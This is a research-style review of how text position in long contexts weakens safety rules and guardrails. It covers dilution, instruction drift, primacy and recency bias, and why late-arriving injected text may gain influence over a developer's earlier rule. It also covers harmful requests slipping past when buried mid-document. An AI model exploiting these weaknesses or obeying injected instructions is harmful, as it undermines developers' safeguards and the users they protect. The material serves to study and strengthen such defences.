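# How position within the context window affects whether safety behavior holds

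## Position in the context window: what varies and how it is measured

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token in a sequence. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Apart from what training stored in its parameters, the model has only this sequence to work from, and the context window is the sequence's maximum length. Context windows have grown quickly. In 2023, the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which features in much of the early research, had a window of about 4,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, has a window of a million tokens, according to the product documentation cited in *The Position Curse* (2026).

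A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A formatting scheme called the chat template joins the messages end to end and inserts special tokens that mark where each one begins and which role it belongs to. The system role contains the developer's instructions, usually at the top. The user role contains the person's messages, the assistant role the model's earlier replies, and the tool role the results from searches, files and programs. A developer's rule can therefore be at the top of the sequence, with tens of thousands of tokens of tool output after it.

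Safety training is a later stage of training in which developers use examples and feedback to make a model decline harmful requests (refusal) and respect limits. Many products add a guardrail, a separate classifier that labels the model's input or output safe or unsafe. In a prompt injection attack, someone with no authority to instruct the model places an instruction in material it will process, such as a web page or an email. In all these cases, safety depends on how a model or classifier responds to a particular stretch of text, and that response can change with the text's position in the context window. Safety behavior is positionally robust if it holds when the text is moved.

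### Four quantities that change together

Position in the context window covers several quantities, and moving a passage or adding text around it changes more than one of them at once. Depth is where the passage starts, from 0% at the beginning of the context to 100% at the end. Distance is the number of tokens between the passage and the point where the model writes its answer. Share is the fraction of the context that the passage takes up. Total length is the size of the whole context.

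Suppose a 200-token rule is at the top of a 2,000-token context, and the conversation then grows to 100,000 tokens. In the last row of the table, the context grows to the same length, but the 98,000 new tokens are above the rule instead of below it.

| Arrangement | Depth | Distance | Share | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule at the top of a short context | 0% | 1,800 tokens | 10% | 2,000 tokens |
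| Rule at the top of a long context | 0% | 99,800 tokens | 0.2% | 100,000 tokens |
| Long context, new text above the rule | 98% | 1,800 tokens | 0.2% | 100,000 tokens |

Between the top two rows, the depth stays at 0%, but the distance grows 55-fold and the share falls to a fiftieth. If the model keeps the rule in the short context but breaks it in the long one, the cause could be distance, dilution (the weakening of a passage's effect as its share falls), or the total length of the input. If the model also breaks the rule in the bottom row, where only 1,800 tokens separate the rule from the answer, distance does not explain that failure.

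If a context has L tokens and p of them come before a passage of s tokens, then the passage's depth is p/L, its distance from the end of the context is L − p − s, and its share of the context is s/L. With the passage fixed, the experimenter can choose only p and L. Changing p alone shifts both depth and distance, and changing L always shifts share. No experiment can therefore change only one of length, depth, distance and share, so any claim that "position" caused a failure should be checked for what else changed.

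### The original experiment

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from one set of question-answering experiments. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the rest were distractors that a search system had ranked as relevant to the question. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and counted an output as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The total length and the answer passage's share of it stayed constant, so the differences in accuracy reflect depth and distance.

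With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first. Accuracy fell to 57.2% when that passage was fifth and 53.8% when it was tenth, then rose to 55.4% when it was fifteenth and 63.2% when it was last. The model scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer. With no passages, it relied on what it had learned in training and scored 56.1%, slightly higher than when the answer was in tenth or fifteenth place.

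Liu and colleagues called the advantage of text near the beginning primacy bias and the advantage of text near the end recency bias. The weaker use of text in between is the "lost in the middle" effect. Together, the three give a U-shaped curve.

The curve already varied between models in 2023. Claude-1.3's accuracy ranged only from 55.9% to 60.1% on the same 20-passage test. LongChat-13B, an open model, scored 68.6% when the relevant text came first and 55.0% when it came last, with hardly any recovery for late text. The smallest Llama-2 model showed a recency effect but almost no primacy effect. In a second task, models had to look up one random string among 300 key-value pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, whereas the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 45.6% at its worst position. Placing the lookup key before the data as well as after it raised that model's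 accuracy to 100%.

The contexts were also short by present standards. Twenty passages came to about 2,950 tokens on average, or 0.3% of a million-token window.

### What later experiments changed

Position had a different effect in longer inputs. The benchmark *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six evenly spaced depths in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs many did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. Part of this preference for recent text arises inside the network. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured a recency bias that grows from layer to layer.

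In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) proposed reconciling the two pictures by measuring input length relative to the model's own window. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each item was a short story containing a few facts, such as who is younger than whom, and two questions, one answerable from a single sentence and the other only by combining sentences. The researchers put the story at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. They measured primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. When both differences were positive, they added them to get the strength of the middle dip; otherwise they set the strength to zero.

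The dip in accuracy for text in the middle was strongest when the input filled no more than about half of the window. Beyond that point, accuracy for text at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for text at the end held up, so only text close to the answer kept an advantage. An early position therefore helps a rule at the top of the context when the window is half empty, but stops helping as the window fills.

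Some of the 2023 data fit this account badly. The 20-passage contexts filled about 72% of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and 18% of the 16,000-token version's, yet the two versions produced almost identical curves, with a strong advantage for the opening passage. How full the window is probably matters, but it can't be the only factor. Models also differ considerably. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth. Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed a U-shaped curve, with accuracy on logical inference falling to nearly 50% in the middle. GPT-5-mini failed at middle to late depths only when the context passed 60% of capacity and the prompt warned it against making things up.

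It is unclear how much position effects matter outside the laboratory. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches passages and adds them to the model's input. With one relevant passage among weak distractors, moving it changed accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. With passages returned by real search systems, ordering them to suit the model's positional bias did no better than shuffling them. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 74.3% with relevant passages in the positions it used best and 74.6% with a random order.

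A favored position increases the influence of any passage placed there, whether relevant or misleading. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a strongly misleading passage had a distracting effect (the probability that the model answers from it when it should abstain) of 36–44% at either end of the input and 28–34% in the middle. Search systems tend to rank relevant and misleading passages high together, so the benefit from one offsets the harm from the other. A safety rule at a fixed place in the context has no such offset, so its position may matter more than the retrieval results suggest.

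In large recent models, the original effect has mostly disappeared on the original kind of task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the 20-document test with a multilingual dataset. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. A faint U-shaped pattern remained in most models, and DeepSeek-V4 still varied by 6.2 points in Arabic. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer varied even less by position. The comparison with 2023 slightly overstates the improvement, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, which makes the right document easier to spot. With 500 questions per position, a two-point gap could be largely due to chance.

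Harder tests show that the problem has not disappeared. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the position of the task rather than the position of a fact needed to solve it. They gave nine models grade-school math problems, each placed at the end or in the middle of a context of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems per condition. The padding was ordinary prose, other math problems with solutions, or other math problems without them.

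With 64,000 tokens of solved problems as padding, the accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% at the end of the context to 8% in the middle. It lost no accuracy with ordinary prose of the same length. The largest drop was 94 points, for Qwen 2.5-7B. Newer models did much better among solved problems, and three of the four newest stayed within 4 points of their end-of-context accuracy at 64,000 tokens. Among unsolved problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on model and length.

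In the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to one of the padding problems when the target problem was in the middle of the context, against 22% when it was at the end. This suggests that the models had often solved a neighboring problem. A context full of unanswered questions leaves some doubt about which one the user wants answered, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their data cannot separate a positional weakness from this kind of interference. The ambiguity is itself part of the safety question, because a harmful request inside a long document is also only one of many passages that the model could treat as the task.

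### Why recall does not settle safety

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether a model can find and use information. In question answering, success depends mostly on finding the information. In tests by Veseli and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of reasoning questions correctly when it had answered the matching lookup question correctly, and 38% when it had not. Position affects rule-following differently from recall, so a model with a flat recall curve will not necessarily keep its rules at every position.

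Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a lasting constraint at the start of a conversation, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then continued without mentioning it. At a chosen turn they split the conversation into two copies, so that asking about the constraint could not influence the behavior under test. They gave the model the next task in one copy and asked it to restate the constraint in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where a model broke the constraint, it restated it correctly in the other copy. The figure was still 84.4% without Gemini 3.1 Pro, a weak model that accounted for many of the failures.

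Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found the same split in a different setting. Seven models drafted research proposals under fixed constraints while a scripted user pressed for more novelty and components over six turns. The models restated their constraints with 97.3% accuracy. The share of these runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but still departed from at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the runs and classed most of the departures as stretched constraints rather than outright violations. The rates depend heavily on the grader, and with GPT-5.4 grading, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

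Neither experiment isolates position. Kruthof's conversations were short by design and the user was applying pressure, while in Zhu and Yuan's main test average performance barely changed between turn 3 (90.9%) and turn 12 (90.0%). The constraints also concerned format, style and budgets more than harm. The two studies do show that a model's correct restatement of its rules is poor evidence that it follows them, so a test that only asks a model to repeat its rules at various depths would miss most of the failures they recorded.

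A test that counts harmful outputs can record a success when the model has only overlooked a harmful request. Suppose a user pastes in an 80,000-token file with such a request in the middle, and the model misses it. The model produces nothing harmful, but it hasn't refused anything, and it might answer the same request at the end of the file. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, repeating the math problem at the end of an 8,000-token context brought every model back to within 4 points of its normal accuracy, so the models had still been able to solve it. Safety that depends on overlooking a request is probably as easy to undo, and it may weaken as models get better at reading long inputs.

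### Three kinds of text whose position matters

A standing instruction is a rule given once that should apply to everything after it. It usually sits at the top of the context window, so with every turn it gets farther from the newest text and makes up a smaller share of the context. The kind of rule may also matter. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prohibitions weaken over a long conversation while requirements to do something persist.

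A refusal trigger is the request or passage that should make the model decline. It is often the user's latest message, immediately before the answer, but it can also be deep inside a document or conversation history. The model should recognize it at any depth. A guardrail's only function is to detect triggers, so missing one is always a failure.

Injected text should have no authority anywhere in the context, although the model may still need to read it as content, for instance to summarize the email that contains it. It tends to arrive in tool results and newly opened documents, so it appears late in the context, often much closer to the answer than the developer's rule. A bias toward recent text would then help the attacker by both strengthening the injected instruction and weakening the rule against obeying it.

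## Why a language model weighs text by where it sits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which only attention moves information from one token to another. A rule at the top of the context can influence an answer 50,000 tokens later only through this mechanism, so explanations of positional bias start with attention.

### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains many attention heads, which run the same procedure in parallel with different learned parameters. Each head uses a token's vector to compute three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value.

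To update token i, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token j it can access. The comparison is a dot product: the head multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It then divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, which keeps the scores in a manageable range:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Training adjusts the queries and keys so that the score tends to be high when token j holds something useful for updating token i. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

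wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and sums the results. The layer then adds this output to token i's existing vector, a step called a residual connection. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector of the final token in the context.

The denominator is the total of all the numerators, so the weights sum to one. One token can gain weight only if others lose it. The exponential is never zero, so every accessible token gets some weight, however irrelevant. That weight may be negligible for a single token, but 30,000 such tokens can together take most of the total.

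### Dilution

Suppose that n tokens in a context of L tokens form a safety rule, and that each of them scores a points higher than every other token. If the other tokens all score s, the softmax denominator is n·e^(s+a) + (L − n)·e^s. Dividing through by e^s gives the rule's share of the attention:

share = n·e^a / (n·e^a + L − n)

With a = 3, each token of the rule gets about 20 times the weight of any other token. For a rule of 50 tokens, the formula gives these shares:

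| Context length L | Advantage a = 3 | Advantage a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 83% | 99% |
| 2,000 tokens | 34% | 91% |
| 32,000 tokens | 3% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.1% | 2% |

As the context grows from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the rule's share of attention falls from 83% to 3%, although neither the rule nor its match with the query has changed. Doubling the rule's advantage to 6 raises its share at 32,000 tokens to 39%. To hold half of the attention, the rule needs an advantage of ln((L − n)/n), which is 1.4 at 250 tokens, 6.5 at 32,000 and 9.9 at a million. Each doubling of the context raises the required advantage by only about 0.7, so a model could in principle learn a large enough advantage to compensate.

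The formula has no term for depth or distance, so the rule gets the same share at the top, in the middle and at the end. Dilution can therefore explain why a rule fails in a long context, but not why it fails in one position and holds in another.

The toy model also treats all other text as equally irrelevant. If 500 of the 32,000 tokens belong to similar-looking instructions with an advantage of 5, a rule with an advantage of 6 gets 16% of the attention instead of 39%. Competing instructions therefore draw more attention away from the rule than the same amount of unrelated padding. But the formula may be too pessimistic about large models, because it describes one head in one layer. A large model has thousands of heads, and a few that score the rule far above other text might retrieve it even if it gets little attention on average. The formula also ignores the value vectors, which determine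 what a given weight contributes to the output.

### The causal mask

During training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. A causal mask keeps later tokens out of the prediction by letting each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As a result, the earlier a token appears, the more tokens can attend to it.

This asymmetry favors early text, and the effect grows with each layer. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and any earlier tokens, and there are no residual connections, the third token's vector after one layer is an equal mix of all three tokens. The second layer again mixes three vectors equally, but the first vector still contains only token 1, and the second is half token 1. The third token's vector is now 61% token 1, 28% token 2 and 11% token 3.

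Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift continues with depth. In a model with attention but no residual connections, the cumulative attention eventually collapses onto the first token, regardless of the text's content. They also trained small networks on data in which the answer was equally likely to be in any position, and the deeper networks favored early positions more. Real models with dozens of layers don't collapse this way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem.

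Two papers from 2026 resolved it by adding the residual connections. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived exactly how influence varies with position in an untrained network, where random queries and keys make attention almost uniform. With H layers and no residual connections, text at relative depth x has an influence of (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!. With one layer, the influence is the same everywhere; with two, it is 4.6 at 1% depth, 0.7 at 50% and 0.1 at 90%. Residual connections add a spike at the end because they carry the last token's own vector straight to the output. The spike covers only that token, which in a chat is usually a formatting marker. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model showed the predicted U-shape over 2,048 tokens. In the trained version, the advantage at the end extended over the final 10–15% of the context, so training evidently spread it backward.

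Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a similar account on ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They predicted an influence profile by multiplying the layers' average attention patterns together, weighting attention against the residual path by its measured strength in each layer. They then compared this profile with each token's measured influence on the next-token prediction. The average distance between the two profiles (0 means identical) was 0.62 without residual connections and 0.09 with them. When they strengthened or weakened the attention branch, the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. Most of the prompts were only 256 tokens long, and they leave open how the influence profile relates to retrieval failures.

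Theorists disagree about whether the U-shape is inevitable. Chowdhury calls it a structural inevitability. In *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon*, Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026) proved that a U-shape with a single lowest point arises in a simplified model, but only under limits on the model's depth. They trace the advantage of early text to the mask and the advantage of late text to a built-in preference for nearby tokens. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) showed that neither the mask nor the residual path forces a U-shape by itself, and that the outcome depends on the trained parameters, the task and the data. GPT-5.2's nearly flat accuracy curve in the tests by Li and colleagues fits better with the view that the U-shape depends on such conditions, although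 a model may also answer correctly using text from a position that has little influence.

There is strong evidence from proofs, untrained networks and interventions that the mask favors early text, but the size of the effect in a large trained model, over hundreds of thousands of tokens, remains uncertain.

### Rotary position encoding

Without a mask or some other source of positional information, attention doesn't account for word order, so shuffling the tokens only shuffles the results. Most open models encode the order with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The difference between the rotation angles for a query at position i and a key at position j depends only on the distance i − j.

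The score is then a sum of waves. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes how the content of the two tokens sets the amplitude of each wave, while the distance between them sets its rotation. The fastest pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token, so it completes a circle about every six tokens. In the original design, the slowest turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token and has barely moved after 1,000 tokens. When a query and key match well, their waves are in step at short distances and partly cancel at long ones.

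RoPE therefore tends to favor late text, which is closer to where the model writes its answer. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives that the expected score falls roughly with the logarithm of distance. RoPE's base determines how slowly the slowest pairs rotate. With a base of 10,000, about half of the pairs have rotated substantially at a distance of 100 tokens, and three quarters at 1,000. The derivation assumes that the match between query and key is spread evenly over the pairs, which may not be true of a trained model.

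*CoPE* (2026) explains that the best-known decay result for RoPE concerns only the upper bound of the score, which can fall without every score falling. It also describes a second kind of decay that matters more for a distant rule, in which the gap in score between related and random tokens shrinks as distance grows. In the dilution formula, the advantage a would then shrink while L grows. At 32,000 tokens, a drop in a from 6 to 5 cuts the rule's share from 39% to 19%.

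Developers can counter this decay by raising RoPE's base, which slows the rotation. Wu and colleagues found RoPE's decay much gentler than that of ALiBi, an alternative encoding that lowers every attention score by an amount proportional to distance. Over several layers, the causal mask favors early text, so the model can favor either early or late text overall. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for transformer-based recommendation systems, where the strength of the positional signal determines whether older or newer items in a user's history count for more.

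The most direct evidence comes from *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024), which tested Llama and GPT-J on classification tasks with worked examples in the prompt. Reducing the positional term in selected attention heads made accuracy less sensitive to the order of the examples on all five datasets. On one of them, SST2, the standard deviation of Llama's accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.18. Positional encoding therefore contributes to recency bias in those models, but they are old and the prompts were short. In untrained networks, Chowdhury found practically the same U-shape with and without the positional encoding RoPE, because rotating random vectors leaves them random.

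### Attention sinks

In many trained models, some attention heads put nearly all their weight on the first token of the sequence, which is then called an attention sink. The softmax is a likely cause, because it forces a head's weights to sum to one even when no earlier token matches the query. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which sinks weakened after researchers replaced the softmax with a function that can assign a weight of exactly zero.

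A sink concentrates attention on one token, though it can look like a strong preference for early text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) tested whether sinks hold any content, using Wikipedia passages on four topics. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the strongest sink received 99% of a head's attention, yet a classifier that read the model's vector at that position identified the topic only 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. In Mistral-7B, the positions that revealed most about the topic received less than 1% of the attention. Part of this result follows from the causal mask, which keeps information about later text out of the first token's vector.

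Ruscio and colleagues also moved the special token that marks the start of a text from the first position to the ninth. In Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, a strong sink appeared at the new position, receiving over 90% of the attention in the most affected head. Position still matters somewhat, because Llama kept a weaker sink at the front, and Qwen, which has no start marker, forms a sink on whatever token comes first.

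A safety rule at the top of the context therefore gains no attention from being near a sink. Within a head, the sink reduces the weights of all other tokens by the same factor, so the relative weights of early and late text stay the same. The evidence that sinks exist is very strong, but there is little reason to think they favor early instructions. They do inflate any measurement that counts attention to the first token as attention to the system prompt.

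### Positional information in hidden states

RoPE gives an attention head only the distance between two tokens, yet trained models also distinguish absolute positions. Ruscio and colleagues traced this to two sources. One is the softmax under the causal mask, whose denominator has five terms for the fifth token and 5,000 for the 5,000th. The other is the hidden states, the vectors passed from layer to layer, which pick up traces of position that carry into later queries and keys. When they removed the mask, 9% to 35% of the absolute-position signal remained, which they attribute to the hidden states. Most of the signal was in the first 25 tokens of their 256-token texts.

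Yu, Jiang and colleagues had already connected such traces to behavior in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (2024). They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In layers 2 to 8, they blocked the correct pair's tokens from attending to anything before them, so that the tokens' vectors resembled those of a pair at the start of the list. They did not change the layers that do most of the retrieval, roughly 15 to 20. Accuracy rose, as did attention to the correct pair in those later layers, and a pair in the middle of the list received almost as much attention as one at the beginning. Reassigning the pair's RoPE position to the end of the list helped less.

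The experiment suggests that positional information in hidden states favors early text. But blocking earlier text also keeps other pairs from mixing into the correct pair's vectors, which could explain some of the gain.

Yu and colleagues then searched for individual channels (single entries in the hidden-state vectors) whose values rise or fall steadily with position. In several model families, rescaling one such channel for the final token's attention improved results on lost-in-the-middle tests by up to 15.2%. This was a practical fix for the models of its time, but later work casts doubt on the idea that one channel holds most of the positional information. Ruscio and colleagues tried to trace the absolute-position signal to particular heads and directions and concluded that it is spread through the network. Hidden states probably favor early text. The evidence for this is moderately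 strong, but the interventions used models much smaller than current ones.

### Distances in the training data

Training can teach a language model to favor the beginning or end of its context, depending on where useful text tends to be in the training data. If the information needed to predict the next token is usually close by, training rewards attention to recent text. If documents also open with titles and summaries, and chats open with instructions, training rewards attention to the beginning too.

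Wu and colleagues tested this by training two-layer networks to find the label of an item in a sequence of eight, where the relevant item was equally likely to be first or last. The networks with positional encoding did best at both ends and worst in the middle, which is a U-shaped pattern. Those with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned only to favor the beginning. The U-shape did not appear when the relevant item was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence.

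Because Wu and colleagues changed the data themselves, the result is good evidence that data can create positional bias. It is weak evidence of how much of the bias in a large model comes from data, since eight items are very different from a book or a coding session. Chowdhury compared an untrained and a trained Qwen2-0.5B and found that the ratio between the most and least influential positions rose from about 100 to about 1,000, so ordinary training deepened the dip in the middle. The data may be part of the reason, but the comparison does not separate it from other aspects of training. Neither study measured the distances between related passages in a real training corpus.

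### From attention to behavior

Many of these explanations assume that a passage that gets more attention has more effect on the answer. The best-known evidence comes from *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a question with 20 documents and averaged its attention over all layers and heads. Documents near the beginning and end got more attention than those in the middle, and this U-shaped pattern remained after the researchers shuffled the documents.

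Hsieh and colleagues then looked at questions the model had answered wrongly when the correct document was in tenth place. In 74% of these cases, the document whose wording most resembled the model's answer was in the half that received more attention. That is a clear correlation, but resemblance is only a rough sign that the model used a document, and the sample includes only wrong answers. They describe the link between attention weights and output as "not necessarily causal".

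The researchers then modeled the attention to a document as the sum of its relevance and a bias for its position. To estimate the bias, they placed a meaningless dummy document at each position and measured the attention it received. They subtracted this from the attention to a real document at the same position to get a calibrated score. When the correct document was in the middle of 20, raw attention ranked it among the top three only 21% of the time, barely above the 15% expected by chance. Calibrated attention did so 68% of the time. The model's attention evidently contained information about which document was relevant, but positional bias obscured it. Adjusting the model's attention in this way raised its question-answering accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

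Yu and colleagues also found that artificially increasing attention to the correct key-value pair improved retrieval accuracy. This is stronger evidence that attention affects the answer than a correlation would be, because a correlation could arise if the same feature of a passage drew attention and separately shaped the answer. The intervention can still have side effects, since adding attention to one passage takes it away from others.

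A token that acts as an attention sink can take almost all of a head's attention and contribute hardly any content. Rahimi and colleagues therefore used gradients rather than raw attention to estimate how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction. In four models with windows of ten words, early text had only a weak advantage, which shrank in later layers. The final layer drew almost entirely on the word just before the prediction. The pattern was nearly identical when they scrambled the words, so it did not depend on what the text meant.

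The interventions by Hsieh et al. and Yu et al. improved the retrieval of facts, but a model can retrieve a rule and still break it. A guardrail model's low attention to a harmful passage, or a model's falling attention to its system prompt over a conversation, is a plausible cause of safety failures that needs its own test. A convincing test would raise attention to the rule or passage at several depths, measure refusals or violations, and compare the result with the effect of an equal increase for an irrelevant passage.

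## How long a safety instruction at the top keeps working

A model may follow its system prompt less closely as a conversation grows, even when the whole conversation still fits in the context window and the model can attend to the prompt at every turn. Researchers call this instruction drift. It differs from losing a rule because software deleted or summarised the text containing it.

### Measuring instruction drift

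Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was the agent under test. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question, and had the agent answer again. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

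The 100 system prompts set a language, a character, an answer format, a multiple-choice response or a fact to remember. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its system prompt within eight rounds. It also began to follow the system prompt of the chatbot simulating the user, which it could only pick up from that chatbot's messages.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that goes to the system prompt. If αₜᵢ is the attention weight on token i when the model generates token t, and the system prompt has n tokens, this share is

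π(t) = αₜ₁ + αₜ₂ + … + αₜₙ

If attention were spread evenly, π(t) would be n/t and would shrink a little with every new token, whoever wrote it. In the attention head they plotted, from LLaMA2-7B, π(t) stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. To explain this, they proved that in a simplified transformer, the vectors of the model's own tokens stay within a narrow range of directions set by the system prompt, whereas a user's text can bring in new directions. On this account, attention to the prompt falls mainly because of text the model didn't write. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 12 conversations and one head of a model with a 4,096-token window. It also shows only that falling attention correlates with falling compliance.

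Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1 and shrinks the weights of all other tokens to make room. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. On LLaMA2-70B-chat this improved compliance but lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Repetition worked better late in the conversation and split-softmax worked better early. The improvement is some evidence that attention affects compliance, although changing every attention head at once may have other effects. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model don't have.

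### Why the influence of a fixed prompt fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, asked how much of a prompt remains in a model's hidden states after a given amount of text. The title refers to a result in physics that a black hole retains almost nothing of the matter that formed it. Xiang compared two runs of a model that began with different prompts and continued with exactly the same text. Any later difference between the hidden states, δ(t), must then come from the prompts. For a network with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens, the theorem states that after t further tokens

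δ(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the network but not on P or t. The factor P/t is dilution. The logarithmic factor comes from what Xiang calls relay, in which later tokens absorb information about the prompt and pass it on to tokens that attend to them. Relay slows the fading, but 1/t eventually outweighs it.

The proof covers transformers with softmax attention over the whole context and a normalisation step before each block. It requires bounded attention scores, which follow from this design. It also requires that vectors entering a normalisation step never come close to zero, which Xiang checked only on measured sequences. The proof does not cover sliding-window attention or methods that scale up attention scores as the context grows.

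The theorem is also uninformative at practical text lengths. It is useful only when the text length t is far larger than P·e^Δ, where P is the prompt length and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that a token assigns. In a trained 160-million-parameter model, the median gap in the early layers was 17 to 18, so for a 30-token prompt, t would have to be far larger than about a billion tokens. Xiang therefore measured the decay directly, over about 2,000 tokens, in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7). With an exponent of −0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. The difference between two unrelated sentences faded at nearly the same rate as the difference between two sentences that varied by one word.

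The fading applies only when the later text is held fixed. In a real conversation, the prompt also shapes the model's replies, which then become part of the context. When Xiang let small models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text alone after 512 tokens, with 81–84% accuracy (chance was 50%). It could no longer recover the prompt's details, wording or genre. An instruction to answer in French can therefore keep working after its direct influence fades, because each French reply makes the next one more likely to be in French.

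Xiang also tested whether extra attention to the prompt prevents the fading, by adding a bonus to the prompt's attention scores that grew with the logarithm of the context length. A half-strength bonus lowered the decay exponent in the last layer measured from 0.65 to 0.48 and increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.6%. A full-strength bonus lowered the exponent to 0.25 and increased perplexity by 16.1%. Applying the same bonus to an equally long stretch of other text lowered the exponent only to 0.63 at half strength and 0.53 at full strength, so it is unlikely that the effect came from disturbing the network in general.

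The bonus had a clearer effect on long single replies than on conversations. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, told to answer only in French, wrote 31% of its 2,048-token replies entirely in French without the bonus and 94% with it. In eight-turn conversations with an English-speaking user, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stayed in French throughout in 78% of conversations without the bonus and 91% with the better of two strengths. With 32 conversations per condition, the difference is only four conversations and could be chance. There was also little room for improvement, since 81–87% of the model's later text was in French anyway. A constant bonus of the same average strength did about as well, so the benefit came from more attention to the instruction rather than from correcting for length.

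The extra attention also caused echoing. The 1.5B model wrote about the instruction in the second half of 56–69% of its long single replies, up from 19%. A plausible reason is that attention brings in everything a passage contains, so the model treats an instruction about French as a subject to write about as well as a rule to follow. The test exaggerated the problem by forcing the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In the eight-turn conversations, echoing in late turns stayed at its usual level.

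### Compliance by turn count in recent models

The 2024 measurements used models that are now several generations old. Yeran Gamage ran a newer test in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, with twelve models and a scripted software-debugging session. At turn 2, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, which put the rules near the top of the context, below the system prompt. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against every rule.

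Gamage recorded results for each rule in four of the models. The table shows the percentage of reports that complied at turns 5 and 25, with each percentage based on 30 trials.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
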